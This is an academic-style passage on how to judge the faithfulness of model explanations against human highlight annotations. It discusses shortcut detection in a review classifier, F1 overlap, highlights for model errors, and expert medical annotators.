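A classifier might call a review negative because it mentions a particular actor. An explanation that marks the actor's name would be faithful but could have an F1 of 0 against human highlights, while one that marks "worst" could score 1.0 without revealing the shortcut. A developer could produce the second kind of explanation by training a separate component to imitate annotators, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not guarantee faithfulness.

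The problem is worse when the model is wrong. Human highlights normally support the correct label, so a faithful explanation of a mistake may rightly differ from them. Brandl and Eberle asked for highlights only when the model had answered correctly, which makes the comparison with people fairer but leaves out the errors a developer would most want to understand.

A human reference is more useful when finding the evidence is part of the task. A doctor who asks a model whether a trial found a benefit may want to see the sentence that reports the result, and medical annotators can mark that sentence. Overlap with their marks then measures whether the model shows the doctor the right evidence, regardless of how it reached its answer. The annotators' expertise matters because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, a lay reader may accept a technical explanation that a doctor would recognise as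 wrong.

Developers can also use human highlights to find a model's shortcuts, once a separate test has shown that the explanation is reasonably faithful. If deleting an actor's name reverses a prediction and no annotator marked that name, the developer has a specific problem to investigate. A low match between the explanation and the highlights is weaker evidence of a shortcut on its own, because the model might have used a valid phrase that annotators skipped to save clicks.
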